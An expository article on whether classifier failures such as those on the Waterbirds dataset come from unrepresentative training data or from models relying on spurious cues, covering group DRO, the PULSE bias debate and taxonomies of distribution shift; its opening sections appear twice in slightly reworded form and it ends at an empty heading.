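# Data Bias and Spurious Features: How Unrepresentative Training Data and Model Preferences Together Produce Reliance on the Wrong Cues

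## Two explanations for the same failure

Programs that classify photographs, documents or medical scans mostly learn the task from examples. Engineers collect inputs, label each one with the right answer, and adjust the parameters of a model, usually a neural network, until its outputs match the labels. Such a model can do well on average and still fail repeatedly on one recognisable kind of case. One common explanation is that the training data held too few cases of that kind, which is usually called data bias. Another is that the model learned to use a cue that tends to accompany the right answer, such as the scenery behind an animal, instead of the animal itself. These explanations call for different fixes, but both often fit the same failing model.

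Ordinary training has a technical name, empirical risk minimisation or ERM. A loss function ℓ puts a number on how wrong the model's output is for one example. ERM looks for the parameters θ that give the smallest average loss over all n training examples, where x is an input and y its label:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;\, x_i, y_i)$$

Every example has the same weight in this sum, so the weight of each type of case equals its share of the data the engineers collected. A type that makes up 1% of the data gets 1% of the weight, however badly the model does on it.

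### The Waterbirds dataset

Much of the research on this problem uses a small artificial dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another. The model has to classify each bird as a waterbird (such as a gull, pelican or mallard) or a landbird. The background is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land.

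The bird is the core feature, the property the model is meant to use. The background is a spurious feature, which means that it correlates with the label in the training data but isn't what the task is about. If a trained model relies on the background, the background has become a shortcut. A model's reliance on a feature is how much its output changes when only that feature changes.

Each image also has an attribute, a recorded property other than the label. In Waterbirds, the attribute is the type of background. Images that share a label and an attribute value form a group. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, and *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists their sizes. *Just Train Twice* (2021) follows the usual practice of calling the groups where bird and background match the majority groups, and the other two the minority groups. The last column below gives the score of a rule that uses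 only the background, answering "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |

The rule gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right (95.0%) and the other 240 wrong. Its average accuracy makes it look like a decent bird classifier, but its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group it handles worst, is zero.

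In the test set, unlike the training set, landbirds and waterbirds are each split evenly between the two backgrounds, so the rule would get exactly half of the images right. But Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set when they report average test accuracy, and on that measure the rule gets 95% again.

A real network does better than the rule but shows a similar pattern. Sagawa and colleagues took ResNet50, a standard image network pretrained on other photographs, and trained it further on Waterbirds by ERM. It reached 100% training accuracy in every group, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group.

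### What the two scores leave open

The data explanation is that 56 pictures were too few for a network to learn what gulls and pelicans look like against a forest, and that several hundred more would shrink the failure. The preference explanation is that the data were good enough. The species alone determines the label in all 4,795 images, so a model that used only the bird could score 100%, five points more than the background-only rule. Training still produced a model that relies on the background, perhaps because the background is easier for a network to extract (researchers call this ease a feature's availability).

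Average and worst-group accuracy cannot decide between these. They do not even establish, in general, that a model uses the background. Imagine two models that both score 90.7% on average and 60% in the worst group. One of them ignores the background entirely. It labels every landbird correctly but only 60% of the waterbirds, wherever they sit, as might happen to a model that had seen three times as many landbirds. The other gets 92.3% right in both majority groups and 60% in both minority groups, so the scenery plainly affects its answers. Weighted by group size, both come to the same average:

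- ignoring the background: 0.768 × 100 + 0.232 × 60 ≈ 90.7
- using the background: 0.950 × 92.3 + 0.050 × 60 ≈ 90.7

All four group accuracies together would distinguish these two models. For the ERM network above, the average and worst-group accuracies are nearly enough. If waterbirds on land are its worst group, at 60%, its average can be 97.3% only if it classifies about 90% or more of the waterbirds on water correctly. A gap that wide between similar birds on different backgrounds suggests that the network relies on the background. But both explanations assume this reliance and differ on its cause, which no score of the finished model can show.

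A comparison in which only one thing changes would give evidence about the cause. Sagawa and colleagues ran half of this comparison, holding the images fixed and varying the training. They compared ERM, which minimises the average loss over all examples, with their alternative, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. They also varied the length of training and the strength of a penalty that keeps the network's parameters near zero.

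| Training on the same 4,795 images | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, one pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| ERM, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| ERM, standard settings, 300 passes | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, one pass through the data | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Group DRO, best settings found | 93.5% | 91.4% |

The averages in the two one-pass rows differ by only 0.6 points, but the worst-group results differ by almost 80. The 56 images therefore held enough information for a network to do well on waterbirds on land, so the data cannot fully explain the failure on this dataset.

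This evidence does not rule out the data as a cause, however. Group DRO uses a group label for every training image, which the ERM loss does not, so the method relied on outside knowledge of what the spurious feature was. The ERM network's accuracy on waterbirds on land was 100% in training but 60% on new pictures, as one would expect if the sample was too small to generalise from. Ordinary training with more such pictures might also have worked. The two explanations are compatible, because a failure can have two causes and changing either one can be enough to prevent it.

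### The argument over "a data problem"

The same ambiguity was behind a public argument in June 2020 that began with PULSE, a system from Duke University for turning a blurry, low-resolution picture of a face into a sharp one. PULSE searches the faces that a separate image generator, StyleGAN, can produce, and returns one that matches the input when shrunk (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020). It does not recover the original face, because many sharp faces shrink to the same few pixels. StyleGAN had learned from Flickr Face HQ, a collection of photographs. When someone gave a public demonstration of PULSE a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it returned the face of a white man.

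Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, was responding to a colleague who had said the picture showed the dangers of bias in AI. "ML systems are biased when data is biased," he tweeted (Synced, 2020). He said the generator's training photographs showed mainly white people, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, answered that she was "sick of this framing". Her next reply was "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (Kurenkov, 2020), published in The Gradient, includes that reply and the rest of the exchange.

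LeCun said the next day that he had not meant to blame data alone, and he listed the features, the model's architecture, the objective and how the model is deployed as other causes of societal bias. He claimed that the bias in this particular system clearly came from the data, and that data had become the main source in general because modern networks learn their own features from raw inputs, whereas engineers used to design them by hand. This claim is narrower and more defensible than the one most of his critics attacked.

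Gebru's objection was also not quite the one that the technical replies took up. O'Reilly's *Power, Harms, and Data* grants that the training data were a problem and takes her to be rejecting the treatment of bias as mainly a matter of mathematics and statistics, since that treatment hides larger issues behind the training set. No experiment on Waterbirds could settle that. Other researchers did argue about training. Yoav Goldberg wrote that systems can amplify a small bias in their data. El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that on one and the same dataset, a loss based on the average error and a loss based on the median error would produce different faces. He offered no experiment, but the PULSE paper contains a derivation that supports the general point. Menon and colleagues show that a system trained to minimise squared pixel error would output an average of all the faces that fit the input, each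 weighted by how likely it is to appear in the dataset. How the make-up of a dataset enters the output therefore depends on the loss. (PULSE itself does not average, which is why its faces are sharp.)

Menon and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias, in a section they added after the controversy. They varied the region of StyleGAN's outputs that PULSE searches and restarted the search from many random points, but neither seemed to matter. On a set of faces balanced by race, PULSE found a match for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and 90.2% of Latino faces, and they judged this variation too small to be the main cause. They concluded that StyleGAN itself produces white faces far more often than others, and cited a count in which 72.6% of its faces were white and 10.1% were Black.

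This places the fault in the generator rather than the search, which fits LeCun's account. But StyleGAN's output depends on its training method as well as its dataset. Generators of its type are prone to mode collapse, in which the output leaves out part of the variety in the training data, and Menon and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the dataset's bias worse. Testing this would require comparing the share of white faces in StyleGAN's output with the share in Flickr Face HQ. A higher share in the output would mean that training had added to the dataset's imbalance, while equal shares would mean that the generator had only reproduced it.

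Hooker (2021) makes the critics' case at length in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*. She disputes the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset and adds no harm of its own. Without denying that data contribute to the harm, she argues that some design choices add less of it than others, and that recognising this opens up remedies less burdensome than comprehensive data collection.

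Hooker's earlier work with Moorosi and colleagues, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), illustrates her point. They studied pruning and quantisation, two ways of shrinking a trained network so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Overall accuracy barely changed, but errors rose steeply on a small subset of examples, and pruning disproportionately harmed performance on underrepresented features. Compression doesn't change the training data, so the extra errors must come from the design decision. Yet they occurred where data were sparse, and I would not know how to divide the blame between data and design in percentages.

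## Two explanations for the same failure

Programs that classify photographs, documents or medical scans mostly learn from examples. Engineers collect inputs, label each one with the right answer, and adjust the parameters of a model, usually a neural network, until its outputs match the labels. A model trained this way can do well on average and still fail repeatedly on one recognisable kind of case. One common explanation is that the training data held too few cases of that kind, which is usually called data bias. Another is that the model learned to use a cue that tends to accompany the right answer, such as the scenery behind an animal, instead of the animal itself. The two explanations call for different repairs, but both often fit the same failing model.

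Ordinary training has a technical name, empirical risk minimisation or ERM. A loss function ℓ puts a number on how wrong the model's output is for one example. ERM looks for the parameters θ that give the smallest average loss over all n training examples, where x is an input and y its label:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;\, x_i, y_i)$$

Every example has the same weight in this sum, so the weight of each type of case is proportional to how many examples of it the engineers collected. A type that makes up 1% of the data gets 1% of the weight, however badly the model does on it.

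### The Waterbirds dataset

Much of the research on this problem uses a small artificial dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another. The model has to classify each bird as a waterbird (such as a gull, pelican or mallard) or a landbird. The scene is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land.

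The bird is the core feature here, the property the model is supposed to use. The background is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. It becomes a shortcut if a trained model relies on it. A model's reliance on a feature is how much its output changes when that feature changes and everything else stays the same.

Each image also has an attribute, which is a recorded property other than the label. In Waterbirds, the attribute is the type of background. Images with the same label and attribute value form a group, so the two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the size of each. *Just Train Twice* (2021) uses the standard terms, calling the two groups where bird and background match the majority groups and the other two the minority groups. The last column below gives the score of a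 rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |

The rule gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right (3,498 + 1,057), or 95.0%, and the other 240 wrong. It looks like a decent bird classifier by average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group it handles worst, is zero.

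Unlike the training set, the test set splits landbirds and waterbirds each evenly between the two backgrounds, so the rule's unweighted accuracy would be exactly 50%. But Sagawa and colleagues report average test accuracy with each group weighted by its share of the training set, which brings the rule's accuracy back to 95%.

A real network does better than the rule but shows a similar pattern. Sagawa and colleagues took ResNet50, a standard image network already trained on other photographs, and trained it further on Waterbirds with ERM. It classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On new images, its accuracy averaged 97.3% but was 60.0% in the worst group.

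### What the two scores leave open

According to the data explanation, 56 pictures are too few for a network to learn what gulls and pelicans look like against a forest, and the failure would shrink with several hundred more. According to the preference explanation, the data were good enough, because the species alone determines the label in all 4,795 images. A model that used only the bird could score 100%, five points more than one that used only the background. Training still produced a model that relies on the background, perhaps because the background is easier for a network to extract (researchers call this ease a feature's availability).

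Average and worst-group accuracy cannot decide between these. They do not even establish, in general, that a model uses the background. Imagine two models that both score 90.7% on average and 60% in the worst group. One of them ignores the background entirely. It labels every landbird correctly but only 60% of the waterbirds, wherever they sit, as might happen after training on three times as many landbirds. The other gets 92.3% right in both majority groups and 60% in both minority groups, so the scenery plainly affects its answers. Weighted by group size, both come to the same average:

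- ignoring the background: 0.768 × 100 + 0.232 × 60 ≈ 90.7
- using the background: 0.950 × 92.3 + 0.050 × 60 ≈ 90.7

The accuracies on all four groups would distinguish these two models. For the ERM network above, we can infer almost as much from its average and worst-group accuracies. If its worst group is waterbirds on land, at 60%, it must classify about 90% or more of waterbirds on water correctly to average 97.3%. Such a wide gap between similar birds on different backgrounds suggests that the network relies on the background. But both explanations assume this reliance and disagree about its cause, which we can't determine by scoring the finished model.

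A comparison that changes only the data or only the training would help identify the cause. Sagawa and colleagues made the second kind, keeping the images fixed and varying the training. Their alternative to ERM, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest loss, instead of the average loss over all training examples. They also varied the length of training and the strength of a penalty that keeps the network's parameters near zero.

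| Training on the same 4,795 images | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, one pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| ERM, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| ERM, standard settings, 300 passes | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, one pass through the data | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Group DRO, best settings found | 93.5% | 91.4% |

The averages in the two one-pass rows differ by 0.6 points, but their worst-group results differ by almost 80. So a network could do well on waterbirds on land with only 56 training examples of them, and the data alone cannot explain the failure on this dataset.

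This evidence does not rule out the data as a cause, though. Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, which the ERM loss never uses, so the method relied on outside knowledge of what the spurious feature was. The ERM network was also perfect on its worst group in training but only 60% accurate on new pictures from that group, as one would expect if the sample was too small to generalise from. Ordinary training with more pictures of waterbirds on land might also have worked. The two claims are compatible, since changing either the data or the training could have been enough to prevent the failure.

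### The argument over "a data problem"

The same ambiguity was behind a public quarrel in June 2020 that began with PULSE, a Duke University system that turns a blurry, low-resolution picture of a face into a sharp one. PULSE searches the faces that a separate image generator, StyleGAN, can produce, and returns one that matches the input when shrunk (Menon, Damian and colleagues, *PULSE*, 2020). It does not recover the original face, since many sharp faces shrink to the same few pixels. StyleGAN had learned from a collection of photographs called Flickr Face HQ. When someone fed a public demonstration of PULSE a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it returned a white man.

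Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded to an academic who had cited the picture as a sign of the dangers of bias in AI. "ML systems are biased when data is biased," he wrote in a tweet that Synced (2020) reproduces. He added that the generator's training photographs showed mainly white people, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, answered that she was "sick of this framing". In another reply, she wrote, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (2020), by Andrey Kurenkov in The Gradient, includes that reply and much of the exchange.

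LeCun said the next day that he had not meant to reduce the problem to data. He listed the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective and the way a system is deployed as causes of societal bias. He claimed that the bias in this system clearly came from the data, and that data had become the main source of bias in general because modern networks learn features from raw inputs, whereas engineers used to design them by hand. This claim is narrower and easier to defend than the one many of his critics attacked.

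The technical replies also did not quite address Gebru's objection. O'Reilly's *Power, Harms, and Data* grants that the training data were a problem, but interprets her as objecting to treating bias as largely a matter of mathematics and statistics, because doing so obscures bigger issues behind the training set. Experiments on Waterbirds could not settle this objection.

Other researchers did argue about training. Yoav Goldberg wrote that systems can amplify a small bias in their data. El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that on one and the same dataset, a loss based on the average error and a loss based on the median error would produce different faces. He offered no experiment, but the PULSE paper contains a derivation that supports the general point. Menon and colleagues show that a system trained to minimise squared pixel error would output an average of all the faces that fit the input, each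 weighted by how likely it is to appear in the dataset. How the make-up of a dataset enters the output therefore depends on the loss. (PULSE itself does not average, which is why its faces are sharp.)

Menon and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias in a section they added to their paper after the controversy. They varied the region of StyleGAN's outputs that PULSE searches and restarted the search from many random points, but neither change seemed to matter. On a set of faces balanced by race, PULSE found a match for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and 90.2% of Latino faces. They judged that these differences in match rates were not the main cause of the bias. They concluded that StyleGAN itself produces white faces far more often than others, and cited a count in which 72.6% of its faces were white and 10.1% Black.

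This places the fault mostly in the generator rather than the search, which fits LeCun's account. But StyleGAN is the product of a training method as well as a dataset. Generators of its type are prone to mode collapse, in which the output leaves out some of the variety in the training data, and Menon and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the dataset's bias worse. To find out, one would have to compare the share of white faces in StyleGAN's output with the share in Flickr Face HQ. A higher share in the output would mean that training had added to the dataset's imbalance rather than only reproducing it.

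The following year Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, made a sustained case that model design contributes to bias, without denying that data do too. She disputes the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset and adds no harm of its own. She argues that some design choices add less harm than others, and that recognising this opens up remedies less burdensome than comprehensive data collection.

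Hooker's earlier experiments show the kind of design choice she means. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, studied pruning and quantisation, two ways of shrinking a network so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Overall accuracy barely changed, but a small subset of examples had disproportionately high errors, and pruning did the most damage on underrepresented features. Compression doesn't change the training data, so the extra errors must come from the decision to compress. But they occurred where the training data were sparse, and there is no obvious way to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the design. Iofinova (2023) follows up on this work in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* and accepts that architecture and training can create or worsen bias, but adds, in LeCun's favour, that bias in a dataset may be hard or even impossible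 to correct during training.

### Which repair to try

Where to spend money and effort depends on the diagnosis. If the problem with Waterbirds is scarcity, the remedy is to collect more pictures of waterbirds on land, and it would take 1,001 more to match the number on water. Collecting more of everything is a poor substitute. A dataset ten times as large in the same proportions would have 560 waterbirds on land, which would help somewhat, but the background-only rule would still score 95% on it.

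If the model's preference causes the failure, the engineers can keep their images and change the loss, the penalty or the length of training, though this also has a drawback. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% but lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%.

Some fixes could count as changes to either the data or the training. LeCun suggested equalising how often each category appears during training, and Alex Rubinsteyn replied that this is "also an algorithmic choice". When Sagawa and colleagues sampled the four Waterbirds groups equally often, worst-group accuracy reached 88.0% without any new images. This could count as a data change because it altered the group frequencies, or as a training change because it used the same images.

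Hooker objects that repairs of this sort require engineers to know in advance which sensitive feature is responsible and to have complete labels for it and all its proxies. Her objection is to resampling and reweighting, but it applies equally to group DRO, which needs group labels. Waterbirds has those labels only because the dataset's creators pasted in the backgrounds themselves.

Changing the training also has a hard limit. If the 240 minority images are removed, bird and background agree in every remaining picture. A rule based on the bird and a rule based on the background then both score 100% in training, and group DRO has no minority group to upweight. Only new pictures or outside knowledge of the task can then give a reason to prefer the rule based on the bird.

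## Kinds of imbalance in training data

The Waterbirds training set is uneven in three ways. Waterbirds make up only 23% of the images, water scenes make up only 26%, and most birds appear in front of the matching scene. This matching causes most of the shortage of waterbirds on land. If the proportions of birds and scenes were the same but there were no link between them, the set would contain about 825 waterbirds on land. It contains 56.

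Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, give a formula that keeps these effects apart. They treat an input x as made up of its core features x_core and its attribute a. Bayes' rule then turns the probability of a label y, given the input, into a product:

$$P(y\mid x)=\underbrace{\frac{P(x_{core}\mid y)}{P(x_{core})}}_{\text{core term}}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{core})}{P(a\mid x_{core})}}_{\text{attribute term}}\cdot\underbrace{P(y)}_{\text{class term}}$$

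The core term is above 1 if these core features are more common among inputs with label y than among all inputs. The attribute term is above 1 if, among inputs with the same core features, the attribute is more common when the label is y. The class term is the share of label y in the data. Yang and colleagues assume that the core term is the same in training and in use, so problems can come only from the other two terms.

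The formula describes an ideal predictor that knows the training distribution exactly, rather than a trained network. In Waterbirds, the background gives such a predictor almost no extra information. Every bird that is clearly a gull has the label "waterbird", so the attribute term for that label is exactly 1 whatever the background. The background helps only when the core features leave doubt, as with a blurred bird, or when a network has so far learned only some of the differences between species.

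Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, call a dataset unbiased if someone who knows the core features learns nothing more about the label from features tied to the attribute. Bias is then whatever a model would pick up even if it had no training error. By this definition, Waterbirds is hardly biased if the birds are clearly visible, even though its groups are very unequal in size. Much of the disagreement over "data bias" is between people using this strict definition and people using a looser one, in which unequal groups are enough.

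### Four kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues define four basic mismatches between a model's training data and the data it is used on. In the table, y′ is another label, a′ is another attribute value, and ≫ means "much greater than".

| Kind | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | $p(y) \gg p(y')$ | $p(y) = p(y')$ |
| Attribute imbalance | $p(a\mid y,x_{core}) \gg p(a'\mid y,x_{core})$ | the two are equal |
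| Spurious correlation | $p(a\mid y,x_{core}) \gg p(a\mid x_{core})$ | the two are equal |
| Attribute unseen in training | $p(a\mid y,x_{core}) = 0$ | $p(a\mid y,x_{core}) > 0$ |

A training set in which one label is nine times as common as the other involves no shift if the ratio is the same where the model is used, though the rarer label may still have too few examples.

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) sort shifts by which probability changes. The overall frequency of a label y is the sum of p(y | a) × p(a) over all values a of an attribute. A spurious correlation changes p(y | a), while rare or missing attribute values change p(a). Wiles and colleagues treat a missing value as the extreme case of a rare one and require the training data to contain at least two other values, so that a model has some chance to learn that the attribute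 is irrelevant.

Training data can include every value of each attribute but lack some combinations of them. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a training set that contains only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts. It has no red hearts, for example. Each colour appears with only one shape, which makes this a complete spurious correlation.

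### Three datasets with the same smallest group

Each of the three training sets below has 1,000 images, two labels and two attribute values. The counts are in the order label 1 with attribute 0, label 1 with attribute 1, label 2 with attribute 0, label 2 with attribute 1. The attribute-only rule predicts whichever label is more common for an image's attribute value.

| Training set | Counts | Attribute-only rule | Always the commoner label | Mutual information |
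|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute imbalance | 450 / 50 / 450 / 50 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Spurious correlation | 450 / 50 / 50 / 450 | 90% | 50% | 0.53 |
| Class imbalance | 450 / 450 / 50 / 50 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The smallest group has 50 images in all three sets, but the attribute helps predict the label only in the spurious-correlation set, where a rule that uses the attribute alone gets 450 + 450 images right. In the attribute-imbalance set, the labels are equally common under each attribute value, so the same rule does no better than random guessing. In the class-imbalance set, label 1 is more common under both attribute values, so the rule always predicts label 1 and would be 90% accurate even without the attribute. A rule that instead predicted label 1 for attribute 0 and label 2 for attribute 1 would get only 450 + 50 images right.

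The last column gives normalised mutual information, which Yang and colleagues use to grade real datasets. It is 0 if attribute and label are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Waterbirds scores about 0.67.

The formula also gives the ideal answer for an ambiguous image. Suppose the image's core features are three times as likely under label 2 as under label 1, and that core features and attribute are independent within each label. In the attribute-imbalance set, the probability of label 2 is 75% whatever the attribute. In the class-imbalance set it is 25% whatever the attribute, because label 1 starts with odds of nine to one. Under the spurious correlation it is 25% if the image has attribute 0 and 96% if it has attribute 1. An ideal model trained on either of the last two sets would therefore assign label 1 to an ambiguous image with label 2 and attribute 0, and only changing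 the attribute would reveal which set the model had learned from.

Yang and colleagues point out that the attribute term in their formula is 1 when attribute and label are unrelated. This holds for rare and common values alike (0.1/0.1 and 0.9/0.9 in the example), so in that case the formula does not support their claim that attribute imbalance causes low confidence on rare attribute values through that term. Any harm from pure attribute imbalance has to come from scarcity, which may be why the methods they tested helped with spurious correlation and class imbalance but hardly with attribute imbalance.

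Real datasets mix these kinds of imbalance. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the usual task is to classify people as blond or not blond. According to *Mind the GAP*, 44% of the images show women who are not blond, 14% blond women, 41% men who are not blond and 1% blond men. An attribute-only rule based on sex scores 85%, the same as always answering "not blond". Sex is still a useful cue, because men make up about 7% of the blond people and 48% of the others. For a photograph with ambiguous hair, learning that the person is a man cuts the odds of "blond" by a factor of seven. The attribute-only score can therefore fail to reflect an incentive that the attribute term captures.

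Assigning a dataset to a single kind of imbalance can also be arbitrary. In MultiNLI, the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is the presence of a negation such as "no" or "never". Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, use the dataset as their example of attribute imbalance, and Yang and colleagues classify it only as that. But Yang and colleagues also describe negation as highly correlated with the "contradiction" label, so the dataset also fits under spurious correlation.

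### Two routes to harm

Estimates from 50 images are imprecise. If half of the birds in a group have some marking, an estimate of that share from 50 images has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, against 2.4 points from 450. How much this matters depends on how much a model can learn from other groups. If label 2 looks the same under both attribute values, the model can learn it from all 500 of its images in the attribute-imbalance set, and the rarity of attribute 1 hardly matters. If it looks different, the model has only 50 images from which to learn how label 2 looks under attribute 1.

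An incentive to use the wrong cue can also do great damage, even without a shortage of examples. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, ran a simulation with the proportions of the spurious-correlation set. Each case consists of two noisy measurements, one that reveals the attribute with about 98% accuracy and one that reveals the label with about 80%. They gave 2,000 cases to TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, and tested it on groups of equal size. Its accuracy averaged about 66% and was about 31% in its worst group.

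A rule that used only the label's own measurement would have scored 80% in every group. On the training data, though, a rule that uses only the attribute's measurement scores higher, at 88%, and the best rule combines the two and scores 91%. The simulation's settings imply that, on groups of equal size, this best rule scores about 66% on average and 35% in each minority group. TabPFN thus did roughly what its training data made optimal. More data in the same proportions would not have fixed the problem, and the results can be explained without assuming that TabPFN favoured one kind of feature over another. Waterbirds is harder to explain, because there the core feature can be enough to determine the label.

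Kim and colleagues also prove that if a model minimises average loss, the gap between its loss on minority cases and on majority cases never shrinks as the majority's share rises above one half. The proof gives no threshold below which a correlation is harmless. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) found, in experiments that included skin-cancer images, that models learned correlations even from weakly biased training data. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* proves that a skewed mix of inputs is enough for a model to pick up spurious features, even if the link between input and label stays the same between training and use.

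When a class has few examples, an irrelevant feature can appear predictive by chance. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a yes-or-no feature that is unrelated to the label and present in half of all images. The chance that it takes the same value in all n images of the rare class is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, or 2^(1−n). That is 1 in 16 for five images, 1 in 512 for ten, and negligible for fifty. But images have many irrelevant features, and a feature can mislead a model without taking the same value in every image. Out of 1,000 such independent features, six or seven would by chance take the same value in at least 35 of 50 images.

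The more common class helps prevent such accidents, since about half of its images will show the same value. Hackstein and Bender note that this does not work for features that the more common class rarely has, such as a copyright tag. They also tested the effect on cell images from the Camelyon17 collection, keeping the rare class at 100 images and making a hospital cue appear in 90% of them but in only 10% of the more common class. The classifier did worst when the classes were equal in size, and in that case it relied partly on colour saturation, which was correlated with the hospital. Adding images of the more common class at first raised the average accuracy across groups, but accuracy had fallen again by the time the ratio reached 30 to 1. Greater class imbalance can therefore reduce reliance on a cue, up to a point.

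### How the imbalances arise

Selection from a single source can produce three of the four kinds of imbalance. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) models a population where label and attribute are unrelated but both influence whether an example enters the training set. Suppose there are 2,000 images, 500 in each group. Keeping 90% of the images with attribute 0 and 10% of the others gives the attribute-imbalance set above. Keeping 90% of the images with label 1 and 10% of those with label 2 gives the class-imbalance set. Keeping 90% of the images in which label and attribute match, and 10% of the others, gives the spurious correlation.

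Selection creates a correlation between the label and the attribute only when it depends on their combination, as when photographers go looking for ducks on ponds. Both can affect the chance of selection without becoming correlated. If that chance is one factor for the label multiplied by another for the attribute, two that were unrelated before selection remain unrelated in the sample.

The attribute responsible for a difference in accuracy may also be one that nobody thinks to check. Alloula and colleagues add a second attribute that splits the data into equal halves. The link between the label and the first attribute holds for 95% of examples in one half and 80% in the other, so a model that predicted the label from the first attribute alone would score 95% and 80% on data with the same mix. Someone who checked only the second attribute would find equal numbers of examples but unequal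 accuracy, and could easily conclude that one half was harder to classify.

The way data is collected has similar effects, even when nobody chooses individual examples. Wiles and colleagues mention hospitals whose equipment stains cell samples differently, and animal photographs taken only at some times of day. If most images come from one hospital, the other hospitals' stains become rare attribute values, and if all the images do, those stains are unseen. If one hospital treats sicker patients, its staining becomes a cue for disease. Whether such a cue is spurious can be a matter of judgement. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is more common among the men in a dataset than among the women. The difference could reflect physiology or unequal healthcare, and the paper leaves it to a domain expert to decide which.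 It also describes a problem that counting examples would not reveal, in which one group is diagnosed later and the same label therefore goes with more severe disease in that group.

Annotation changes the labels but not the inputs. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) uses the term annotation disparity for cases in which annotators apply different criteria to different groups. For example, if each of the four groups has 250 images and annotators record 200 of the 250 images with label 2 and attribute 1 as label 1, the counts become 250/450/250/50. The attribute values are still equally common, but label 2 now makes up half of the images with attribute 0 and a tenth of those with attribute 1. Because the attribute helps to predict the annotators' errors, even a model that used the core features perfectly would predict the recorded labels better if it also used the attribute. This is dataset bias in Jones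 and Glocker's strict sense.

Whether a network learns label errors concentrated in one group depends on how well it can identify that group from the input. Jones and Glocker mislabelled a quarter of the positive cases in one patient group as negative, then tested the resulting models on correct labels. They repeated this for eleven pairings of a medical image dataset with a patient attribute. Where the groups were easy to tell apart, accuracy fell in the mislabelled group. Where a separate classifier struggled to tell them apart, the false labels did no statistically significant damage, because a model that cannot distinguish the groups has to apply one pattern to both, and most of the labels still supported the right pattern.

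A test set made by randomly splitting the same data will share all of these faults. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, raise this objection to a study of chest X-rays. The study's data plausibly combined an unrepresentative population, differing disease rates and uneven labelling. They argue that differences in accuracy between groups are hard to interpret when the test data has the same bias.

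### Converting a correlation into an imbalance ratio

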